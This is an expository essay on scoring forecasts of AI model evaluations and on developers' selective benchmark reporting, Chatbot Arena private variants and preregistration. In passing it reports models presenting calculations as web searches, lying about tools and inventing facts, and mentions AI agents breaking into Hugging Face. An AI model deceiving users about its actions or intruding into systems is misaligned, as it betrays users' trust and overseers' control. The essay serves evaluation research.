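A proper score encourages honesty if forecasters want a good score, but in a contest with one prize they want to beat everyone else's score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes an event is 80 percent likely and another who believes it is 90 percent likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20 percent likely. If she reports 95 percent instead, she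 wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning from 20 to 80 percent.

Some contest entrants choose their forecasts partly by guessing what their rivals will submit. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. He modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

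Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of winning. For two forecasters, the first one's chance is

1/2 + (rival's Brier score − own Brier score)/2.

The forecaster who believes 80 percent now expects a 50.5 percent chance of winning if she reports 80 and a 49.4 percent chance if she reports 95. But a worse forecaster often wins. If there are many independent questions, the organiser can solve this by running a separate lottery for each one and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. An organiser with few questions would do better to pay everyone according to their score, or to publish the scores and offer no prize.

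### Benchmark scores and other numbers

Maria Keller, the invented forecaster who sealed a prediction about Model 5, gave a best guess of 60 percent and an 80 percent interval from 52 to 69. The model scored 57.2. Her sealed plan scored only the best guess, but a plan could also score the interval. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain how in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. For an interval from l to u and a result x, the interval score is

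(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the interval).

For an 80 percent interval, α is 0.2, so each point by which the result falls outside the interval adds a penalty of 10. A forecaster who gave a narrower interval than Keller's, from 56 to 64, would score better than Keller if the result fell inside it, but much worse if it fell outside.

| Result | Keller, 52 to 69 | Rival, 56 to 64 |
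|---|---|---|
| 57.2 | 17 | 8 |
| 50.0 | 17 + 20 = 37 | 8 + 60 = 68 |

The quantile score covers the best guess as well. A quantile is a value that the forecaster expects the result to fall below with a stated probability τ. Keller's 10, 50 and 90 percent quantiles are 52, 60 and 69. The penalty for each quantile v is

2τ(x − v) if the result is above v, and 2(1 − τ)(v − x) if it is below.

For a result of 57.2, her penalties are 1.04, 2.80 and 2.36, with an average of 2.07 points.

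A forecaster who gives a full probability distribution can use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ x])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability of a result of z or less, and 1[z ≥ x] is 1 if the result was z or less and 0 otherwise. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) explains that the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to a score of exactly 55 and 50 percent to exactly 65. Between 55 and 65, F is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 at every point, and the CRPS is 0.25 × 10, or 2.5. Someone who had simply predicted 60 would have a CRPS of 2.8, the distance between 60 and the result.

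The logarithmic score also works for distributions, but it doesn't measure how close a forecast came to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital demand, one centred on 60 beds and the other, slightly narrower, on 80. If 190 patients arrive, the forecast of 60 gets the better logarithmic score, because its wider spread gave slightly more probability to 190. The forecast of 80 does better on an average of quantile scores, where lower is better, with 88.9 against 105.3 (figures as corrected in Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). A hospital would have preferred the forecast of 80, which would have led it to prepare more beds.

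### Rates of misbehaviour

For a rate, OpenAI's team used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which applies the logarithmic score to every reply and averages the results. If a grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate is q, the loss per reply is

−[K ln(q) + (N − K) ln(1 − q)] / N.

This scoring rule is also proper. For calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.4 presented calculations as web searches, the observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000 replies. The simulation's forecast was 1.7, and the baseline, GPT-5.2's rate, was 11.0.

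| | Forecast (1.7) | Baseline (11.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from replies with calculator hacking | 0.003866 | 0.003208 |
| Loss from all other replies | 0.000017 | 0.000110 |
| Total per reply | 0.003883 | 0.003318 |

The forecast's loss is higher by about 0.00056 per reply (Williams and colleagues give 0.00057, from unrounded rates). The forecast had predicted less calculator hacking, which lowered its loss a little on the replies without hacking but raised it about seven times as much on the replies with hacking.

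The difference per reply looks tiny because nearly all replies are harmless and add almost nothing to either forecast's score. Over 100,000 replies, it adds up to 56. If the replies were independent, the observed count would be e^56 times as likely under the baseline as under the forecast.

### How the choice of score decided the verdict

The simulation had a lower loss than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but a higher average loss. Multiplying the differences in loss by 100,000 makes it easier to see why. A positive number means the simulation did worse.

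| Category | Difference in loss × 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Invented facts | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | +57.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | +13.8 |
| Lying about tools | −97.4 |
| The other 16 together | −8.4 |
| All 20 | +64.6 |

Common behaviours affect the score most. A forecast of q when the observed rate is r scores worse than a perfect forecast by about r ln(r/q) − (r − q). The simulation underestimated invented facts by a factor of 2.5 and support for extremism by a factor of 3.5, but support for extremism is so rare that the error on invented facts worsened the score about 40 times as much.

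Other ways of combining the same 20 results give different verdicts. The ratio errors in the table come from the published rates.

| Way of combining the results | Simulation | No change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories won | 11 | 9 | Simulation |
| Average likelihood loss (registered) | 0.000032 higher | | No change |
| The same, without invented facts | 0.000018 lower | | Simulation |
| Typical ratio error, with equal weights | 1.75× | 1.80× | Simulation |
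| The same, with large errors weighted more | 2.4× | 2.1× | No change |

(The fourth row averages the logarithms of the ratio errors and converts back. The last row squares the logarithms first.)

The team can report the result without the invented facts category as an exploratory finding, but it must not replace the registered result. Excluding the category would reverse that result, and although OpenAI has a reason to distrust its grader there, nobody would have looked for a reason to exclude the category if it had helped the simulation. A critic could as easily find a reason to exclude lying about tools, the simulation's greatest success, and that would make the simulation's total deficit 2.5 times as large. With 20 categories, people on either side can usually find an exclusion that suits them.

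The team could instead have registered weights before seeing the outcomes. It could have divided each category's loss by GPT-5.2's rate, so that an error of the same proportion counts about equally in rare and common categories. The score remains proper because the weights don't depend on GPT-5.4's results. With these weights, the "no change" forecast would still have won on the published figures, this time because of calculator hacking alone. The team could also have weighted categories by severity, so that help with violent crime counts for more than needless requests for confirmation. People will disagree about severity weights, which is a good reason to settle them before the results are known.

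Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when scoring forecasts of large and small outbreaks. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) take logarithms of forecasts and outcomes before computing the CRPS, so that it measures relative error. The score stays proper, and on European COVID-19 forecasts this changed which models ranked highest. The same approach would suit time horizons, where a two-hour error matters far more for a two-hour horizon than for a 100-hour one.

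The registration should also state whether forecasters should report the mean, the median or some other summary of their beliefs, because the best choice depends on the scoring rule. Suppose someone thinks a rate has a 60 percent chance of being 10 per 100,000 and a 40 percent chance of being 60. To minimise their expected loss, they would forecast the mean, 30, if scored by likelihood loss, or the median, 10, if scored by average log-ratio error.

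### Measuring skill against a baseline

A skill score compares a forecaster's penalty with that of a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's penalty / baseline's penalty)

A forecast's skill is 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it matches the baseline, and negative if it is worse than the baseline. Keller's average quantile penalty was 2.07. The baseline, the previous model's score of 51.4, was 5.8 points from the result, so her skill is 1 − 2.07/5.8, or 0.64.

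This overstates her skill, because the baseline had no interval. If, judging by past scores, a new model usually lands within 8 points of the last one, a fairer baseline is 51.4 with an 80 percent interval from 43.4 to 59.4. Its penalty is 3.0, and Keller's skill falls to 0.31. For several questions, it is better to average the penalties before dividing. If the baseline misses one result by 0.1 points and the forecaster misses it by 2, the skill on that question is −19, which would dominate an average of the per-question skills.

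Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two comparisons, in both of which higher is better. The Baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance. For a yes-or-no question, it is

100 × (ln(probability given to the outcome) − ln(0.5)) / ln(2),

so an 80 percent forecast earns +68 if right and −132 if wrong. Chance is easy to beat on a question whose answer is almost obvious. The Peer score is tougher, because it is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average of everyone else's on the same question. If three people give 80, 60 and 50 percent to something that happens, their Peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. These always add up to zero.

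### Different questions at different times

Forecasters who choose their own questions can get a low Brier score by choosing easy ones. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven language models and attributes 85.2 percent of the variation in their Brier scores to the question and 0.5 percent to the model.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) standardises scores within each question by subtracting the average score and dividing by the spread. The ForecastBench test adjusts each Brier score for the question's estimated difficulty, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). Both methods need many forecasters per question. A developer's private forecasts lack these, so they have to be compared with a registered baseline instead.

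Late forecasters have more information than early ones. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each forecast with the median of the 11 before it, which were made with roughly the same information. Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole time a question is open and counts zero for any period before their first forecast, so someone who joins on the last day already knowing the answer gains very little.

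Questions that can resolve early need another rule. Suppose a question asks whether a company will release a model by December 31, and someone forecasts 80 percent from January 1 until the release at the end of March. Metaculus gives them +68 for that quarter of the year and zero for the rest, an average of +17. Without the zeros, people could inflate their scores by forecasting nearly 100 percent early on and lowering it later, because the question can resolve as Yes in March but as No only in December.

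Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by their total Peer score, counting skipped questions as zero, and gives prizes in proportion to the square of that total. It considers this method essentially proper if a tournament has enough independent questions. It also reduces the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others.

### Twenty questions about one model

Questions about a single new model are rarely independent. If its training goes unusually well, it will probably beat forecasts in coding, mathematics and hacking together. A fault in the simulation software can spoil many misbehaviour forecasts at once. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as this many independent questions:

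n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the forecast errors on 20 questions about one model had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, the questions would provide about as much information as three independent ones, since 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) is about 3. Even 1,000 questions about that model would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones. Asking five questions about each of four models would be equivalent to about nine, if the errors for one model were unrelated to those for the others.

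This also weakens the statistical tests on GPT-5.4. The team's test assumes that each category's result could have gone either way, independently of the others. If forecasts for different categories tend to be wrong together, a p-value of 0.047 overstates the evidence that the simulation beat the older test prompts. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common test for comparing forecasters has no widely accepted extension for this kind of dependence.

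Correlation between questions also helps reckless forecasters win. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin flip that gives every question in a set a two thirds chance of resolving Yes after heads and a one third chance after tails. Without knowing the result, a forecaster should say 50 percent each time, for an average logarithmic penalty of 0.69. Someone who always says 67 percent will average 0.64 after heads and 0.87 after tails. That is worse on average, but in a large contest some reckless forecaster will have guessed the coin flip correctly and will probably finish first. A leaderboard for one model may therefore mainly show who guessed correctly that its training had gone well.

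Even the observed rates depend on when they are measured. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next, though changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. The same forecast might have scored noticeably better or worse against data from a different fortnight.

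To test a method's skill, forecasters can score it on several releases and count each release as roughly one test. A method no better than the baseline has about a 1 in 32 chance of beating it on five releases in a row, so five straight wins would be fairly good evidence of skill. OpenAI released four of the models in its study between August 2025 and March 2026, and at that pace five releases would take less than a year. But OpenAI has changed its simulation substantially between releases, and a win for an old version is weaker evidence about the new one.

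## Choosing evaluations after seeing the results

Predictions can be scored only against reported results. A developer that runs fifty tests and publishes twelve can make its model look better or safer than it is, even if all twelve numbers are correct. It can also improve its forecasting record by waiting until it has seen the scores to decide which tests count.

The scores that developers publish seem mostly accurate. Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA, a test of very hard science questions, with scores from its own runs and found that most agreed closely. But we can't learn much from this kind of comparison about scores that a developer never published. Mistral, for example, had not reported a GPQA score for Mistral Large, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company endorsed.

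### What picking the best result does to a score

Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model that are all equally good. If each answers 500 questions and gets about 70 percent right, the standard error of each score is about 2 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 3 points, above the variants' true accuracy.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 2 |
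|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

These figures assume that each variant's luck is independent of the others'. If all ten answer the same 500 questions, an easy set of questions helps every variant, so the excess is smaller.

Some variants are better than others, so picking the highest-scoring one also improves the product. If the variants' true levels have a standard deviation of 2 points and the standard error is also 2, the highest-scoring of ten will score about 4.4 points above the average variant, with half of that lead due to real differences and half to luck. The developer can separate the two by testing the chosen variant again on new questions and publishing only the second score.

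Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and the developer compares them on 20 benchmarks. On each, a model's score has a standard error of 2 points. About three of the benchmarks will show a gain of 3 points or more by chance, and those gains will average about 4.5 points. If the developer announces only these three results, the new model will appear to be better than the old one.

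When a test measures dangerous capabilities, a company is tempted to report its lowest score. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50 percent on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its new model's true score is 52 percent. A single run with a standard error of 2 percentage points will come out below 50 percent about 16 percent of the time. If the company does ten independent runs and reports the lowest score, that score will be below 50 percent about 82 percent of the time.

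### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about two million of these contests and found that some companies could test many unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

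Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the site. They disclose this and say that their experience submitting models prompted the study.

To measure the advantage, researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

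LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the gap between the identical copies' scores is ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score exploits that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are 95 percent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high.

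LMArena's own estimate of the bias is lower, at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. This implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the two estimates differ mainly in the assumed precision of each variant's score. Singh and colleagues summarize their simulation as showing that testing ten variants adds about 100 points, far more than either estimate. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that 20 variants add about 50 points, and the two figures can't describe the same simulation. LMArena points out that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, so it is poor evidence of how large the effect is.

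LMArena also argues that the bias soon fades, because users keep voting after the release. If the first 3,000 votes have a bias of 11 points and the next 9,000 have none, the combined score is only about 3 points too high. However, companies and journalists quote the score on launch day, when the bias is largest. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The label would not apply to a company that tested exactly ten, as Google did.

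The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew they could submit them. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may use it, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025.

Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants each company can test at once, perhaps to three. Under the policy it updated in September 2025, LMArena still publishes results only for models that the public can use (LMArena, 2025), so readers can't see how many variants a company tried or how the unreleased ones scored.

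Fresh votes don't help if the model on the leaderboard isn't the one people can use. Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the Arena, and the ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it, according to The Decoder.

### Methods that the competitors choose

A developer can also pick the best of many answers to a single question. In July 2025, AI companies announced gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* explains that models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, six attempts give it a 74 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution. If it can also identify the correct solution, it will score far higher than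 it would with a single attempt.

The Sizzle quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned against comparing AI systems with each other or with the students without a "controlled test methodology that was not self-selected by the competing teams". Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the Olympiad could not validate the companies' methods, including how much compute they used and whether people helped.

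OpenAI did not take part in the Olympiad's official event for AI companies and arranged its own grading. It could have withheld a bad result without anyone knowing it had tried. If each company had declared beforehand that it would compete and what method it would use, outsiders could have counted the failures too.

### Which benchmarks developers leave out

No published study appears to track which benchmarks developers drop from one release to the next. A researcher could compare the benchmarks listed in successive system cards, run the missing ones on the new models, and check whether developers tended to drop the ones their models did badly on.

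The closest evidence comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of how people report evaluations, which collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. The researchers say that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, which leaves gaps that are very hard to define. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold about half the time.

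This is consistent with Epoch's finding, which concerns a single well-known test. It may also reflect different settings, because 96.5 percent of the results in the survey lack at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

Developers often have good reasons for dropping a benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after finding faulty problems in it, and a test on which every model scores 99 percent doesn't help readers compare models. But a developer can find a plausible reason to drop almost any test, and readers can't tell whether the developer would still have dropped it if the score had been good.

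### Registering the list of tests

The remedy is for the developer to register its evaluations, settings and decision thresholds before it tests the model. It doesn't have to predict any results, so this asks less of it than a forecast would. If it also makes forecasts, the list fixes which tests will count towards its score. An invented company might register the following:

| Item | Entry | What it prevents |
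|---|---|---|
| Model | The snapshot of Model 5 that goes on sale | Testing many snapshots and reporting the best |
| Tests | All 30 on a list, with version numbers | Leaving out bad results |
| Settings | The harness, budget, safeguards and number of attempts for each test | Choosing the most flattering setting |
| Statistic | The average of five runs | Reporting the best or safest run |
| Threshold | Extra safeguards if the model scores 50 percent or more on the virology test | Moving the threshold after a worrying score |
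| Faulty tests | The score stays in the report, with an explanation of the fault | Quietly dropping a test |
| Publication | Every result, in the system card | Delaying bad news |

The threshold needs as much care as the list of tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers tests in which people or programs try to make a model produce something harmful. If the model does so with probability p on each of n independent prompts, the chance that it produces nothing harmful in the whole test is

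(1 − p)^n.

A model that fails on average once in 100 attempts has a 0.5 percent chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure, while one that fails once in 1,000 has a 59.4 percent chance. The developer would need nearly 3,000 prompts to bring the second model's chance below 5 percent.

Suppose a developer wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but runs only 520 prompts and sees no failures. These results are enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, so the developer could report that and never mention its original target. Kaur's reporting template therefore requires the developer to state the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, "prespecified, not chosen post hoc". Kaur also proposes that developers register the types of harm, the prompt sampling method and the decision criteria before they decide whether to release the model.

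The template may currently be a lot to ask of developers. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful responses and trials.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society before drawing up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A related criterion in the standard is that a developer should state what would have falsified its conclusions, and whether it registered those conditions in advance. For example, a developer might write, "We would have concluded that the model was dangerous if it had matched the average virologist on this test."

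Publishing such conditions could sometimes help an attacker. For sensitive details in general, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. A developer could register its thresholds with the same body. The standard also includes a question about whether the developer has predicted how its models will perform in the near future. Outsiders could score such a prediction.

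### How three developers' reports compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used the standard to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them graded most of the evaluations independently, and all three settled disagreements together. The companies could comment before the work was finished.

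Of the 23 criteria, eight were met in full by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the other seven, which include the criterion on falsification. The companies published these reports in spring 2025, before the standard existed, so the grades show what developers did without being asked. Practice may have improved since.

The comparison also shows how much can depend on the choice of test. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from several options. It scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required picking all the correct answers. There o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35, an improvement in a dangerous skill that the easier version had missed. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder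 version after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI was not avoiding it.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but left out the scores of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was possibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts because they took the harder version of the test. The original report showed a modest improvement on earlier models, but not that Gemini performed at about the level of an expert.

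Evaluation Cards, the reporting system built by Reuel and colleagues, don't show whether a developer registered its plans. The framework includes registration and the commitments evaluators make before a test, but the online cards cover only items likely to appear in published documents and leave the rest to registries.

### Preregistering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tests a way to prevent p-hacking by researchers who use language models as tools, for example to sort thousands of documents. Such a researcher can reword the instructions, change the settings and rerun the model until the result looks interesting. Ordinary registration offers little protection, because the researcher can try everything out on the model before registering.

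Their solution is to commit to a model that doesn't exist yet:

1. The researcher settles the method using current models.
2. The researcher registers the full method, along with a rule that says which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for a release.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on the first eligible model to come out.

The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to tell whether a new model qualifies. Their registration limited eligibility to general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They excluded small versions and specialised models, such as those for code or images. If several models came out together, the first one listed on OpenRouter counted. If more than half of a model's answers were unusable, they would discard that model and move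 to the next.

They also provide a template for the registry AsPredicted. It asks for:

- confirmation that the researcher has no results from the future model
- the expected effect and the rule for choosing the model
- the exact instructions and settings
- the formula for the outcome and the statistical tests
- what counts as an invalid answer, and when to abandon a model
- the number of items and the version of the dataset
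- what to do if a company launches a new family of models or withdraws an old one

A test of the idea used two questions with known answers. One was what share of 100 scientific peer reviews AI had written. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was zero. The other was how often people had eaten fewer calories on the second of two consecutive days, according to their food diaries. Nothing had been done to change their diets, so the right answer was about 50 percent.

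The team tried 11 combinations of instructions and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as successful if the model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53 percent of the time. Then they checked whether the same combination also worked on the next model released.

| Question | Successful manipulations | Failed on the next model | Share that failed | 95 percent interval |
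|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5 to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2 to 83.7% |

The study was registered on March 25, 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20. Of the seven combinations that had worked on GPT-5.4, the model before it, six failed on Grok. GPT-5.4 was not on the registered list of earlier models because it had just come out, but including it did not raise the failure rate. Judging by the published figures, starting from GPT-5.3 instead would have given five failures out of five.

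Part of this success comes from the lenient threshold for the food diaries, which was 53 percent. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would have required 59 percent. A coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31 percent of the time, so a combination can easily work once by luck and fail the next time. In the published table, 24 percent of all usable food-diary results reached the threshold, compared with 27 percent for combinations that had worked on the previous model. The protocol therefore removed nearly all the advantage of searching for a good combination, but the false-alarm rate was still that of an honest test, which this threshold made high.

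The protocol did not make real effects harder to find. When the team altered the mix of food diaries to create a true difference, a run on the next model detected it about as often as a second run on the original model. The wait was also short, since an eligible model typically came out about ten days after registration.

A dishonest researcher could still register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked, just as a forecaster can reveal only the successful predictions. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions. This makes the practice harder on AsPredicted, but a researcher could still vary the wording or use several registries.

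### What carries over to developers

An outside evaluator could use the protocol almost unchanged. The evaluator could choose its tests, harness and thresholds using today's models, register them, and then apply them to the next model that meets a stated rule.

When a developer registers predictions about its own next model, the protocol loses its main protection once training is under way, because the "future" model is already on the developer's computers. Unlike an outside researcher, the developer can also train that model to do well on the tests it has registered.

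The developer can still adopt much of the template, especially the rule for choosing the model and the plan for tests that go wrong. It would get closest to the original protocol by registering its list before training begins.

### Objections to a fixed list

Developers should be able to add tests when new risks appear, as long as they label each addition with its date and reason, much as OpenAI openly registered an amendment to its GPT-5.4 forecasts. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, a developer would have been foolish to stick to a list of tests it had registered in June.

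Even with labels, a developer can draw attention away from 12 disappointing registered results by adding 30 flattering ones, and journalists may ignore the labels. A stricter rule would let the developer use added tests to raise its assessment of a risk but not to lower it. The developer would have to accept some false alarms, including those from registered tests that turned out to be faulty.

With a fixed list, the developer also knows what to train for. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions resembling those on Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and doesn't represent the live site. The result is still relevant here because a registered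 list would consist largely of fixed tests like ArenaHard.

A partial solution is for the developer to register the test's name and purpose while an independent body keeps the questions secret. This prevents the developer from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar questions. Before the second round of First Proof, a competition in which AI systems try to solve ten mathematical problems, a team from ETH Zurich asked mathematicians for practice problems and received 30 within days. It then solved six of the ten competition problems, the best result of the four teams, according to Nature. Such practice is legitimate, but it makes the score a worse guide to how the system would do on unfamiliar work.

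Questions also stop being secret once they reach the developer's servers. Even on Chatbot Arena, where users write new questions every day, 7.3 percent of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. An independent body would have to replace its questions regularly, or run the model on computers the developer can't monitor. Readers would also have to trust that the hidden questions were good, though the body could publish one or two examples.

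The hardest problem is that a developer can run the tests privately and then register only those the model passed. An embedded evaluator who could read a complete log of evaluation runs would be able to detect this. The log would also show how many variants the developer had tried, so readers could allow for the role of luck in the best score.

A benchmark run takes little effort, and an engineer can do one outside the usual system or use a close copy of the test under another name. Developers also test snapshots throughout training for ordinary engineering reasons, so a log of benchmark runs might contain thousands of entries, and the evaluator would have to judge which runs had influenced the developer's list of evaluations. If the developer registers its list before training starts, it has no model to try the tests on. But that list may be many months old by the time the model is finished,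 and it will need more additions than a list registered later.
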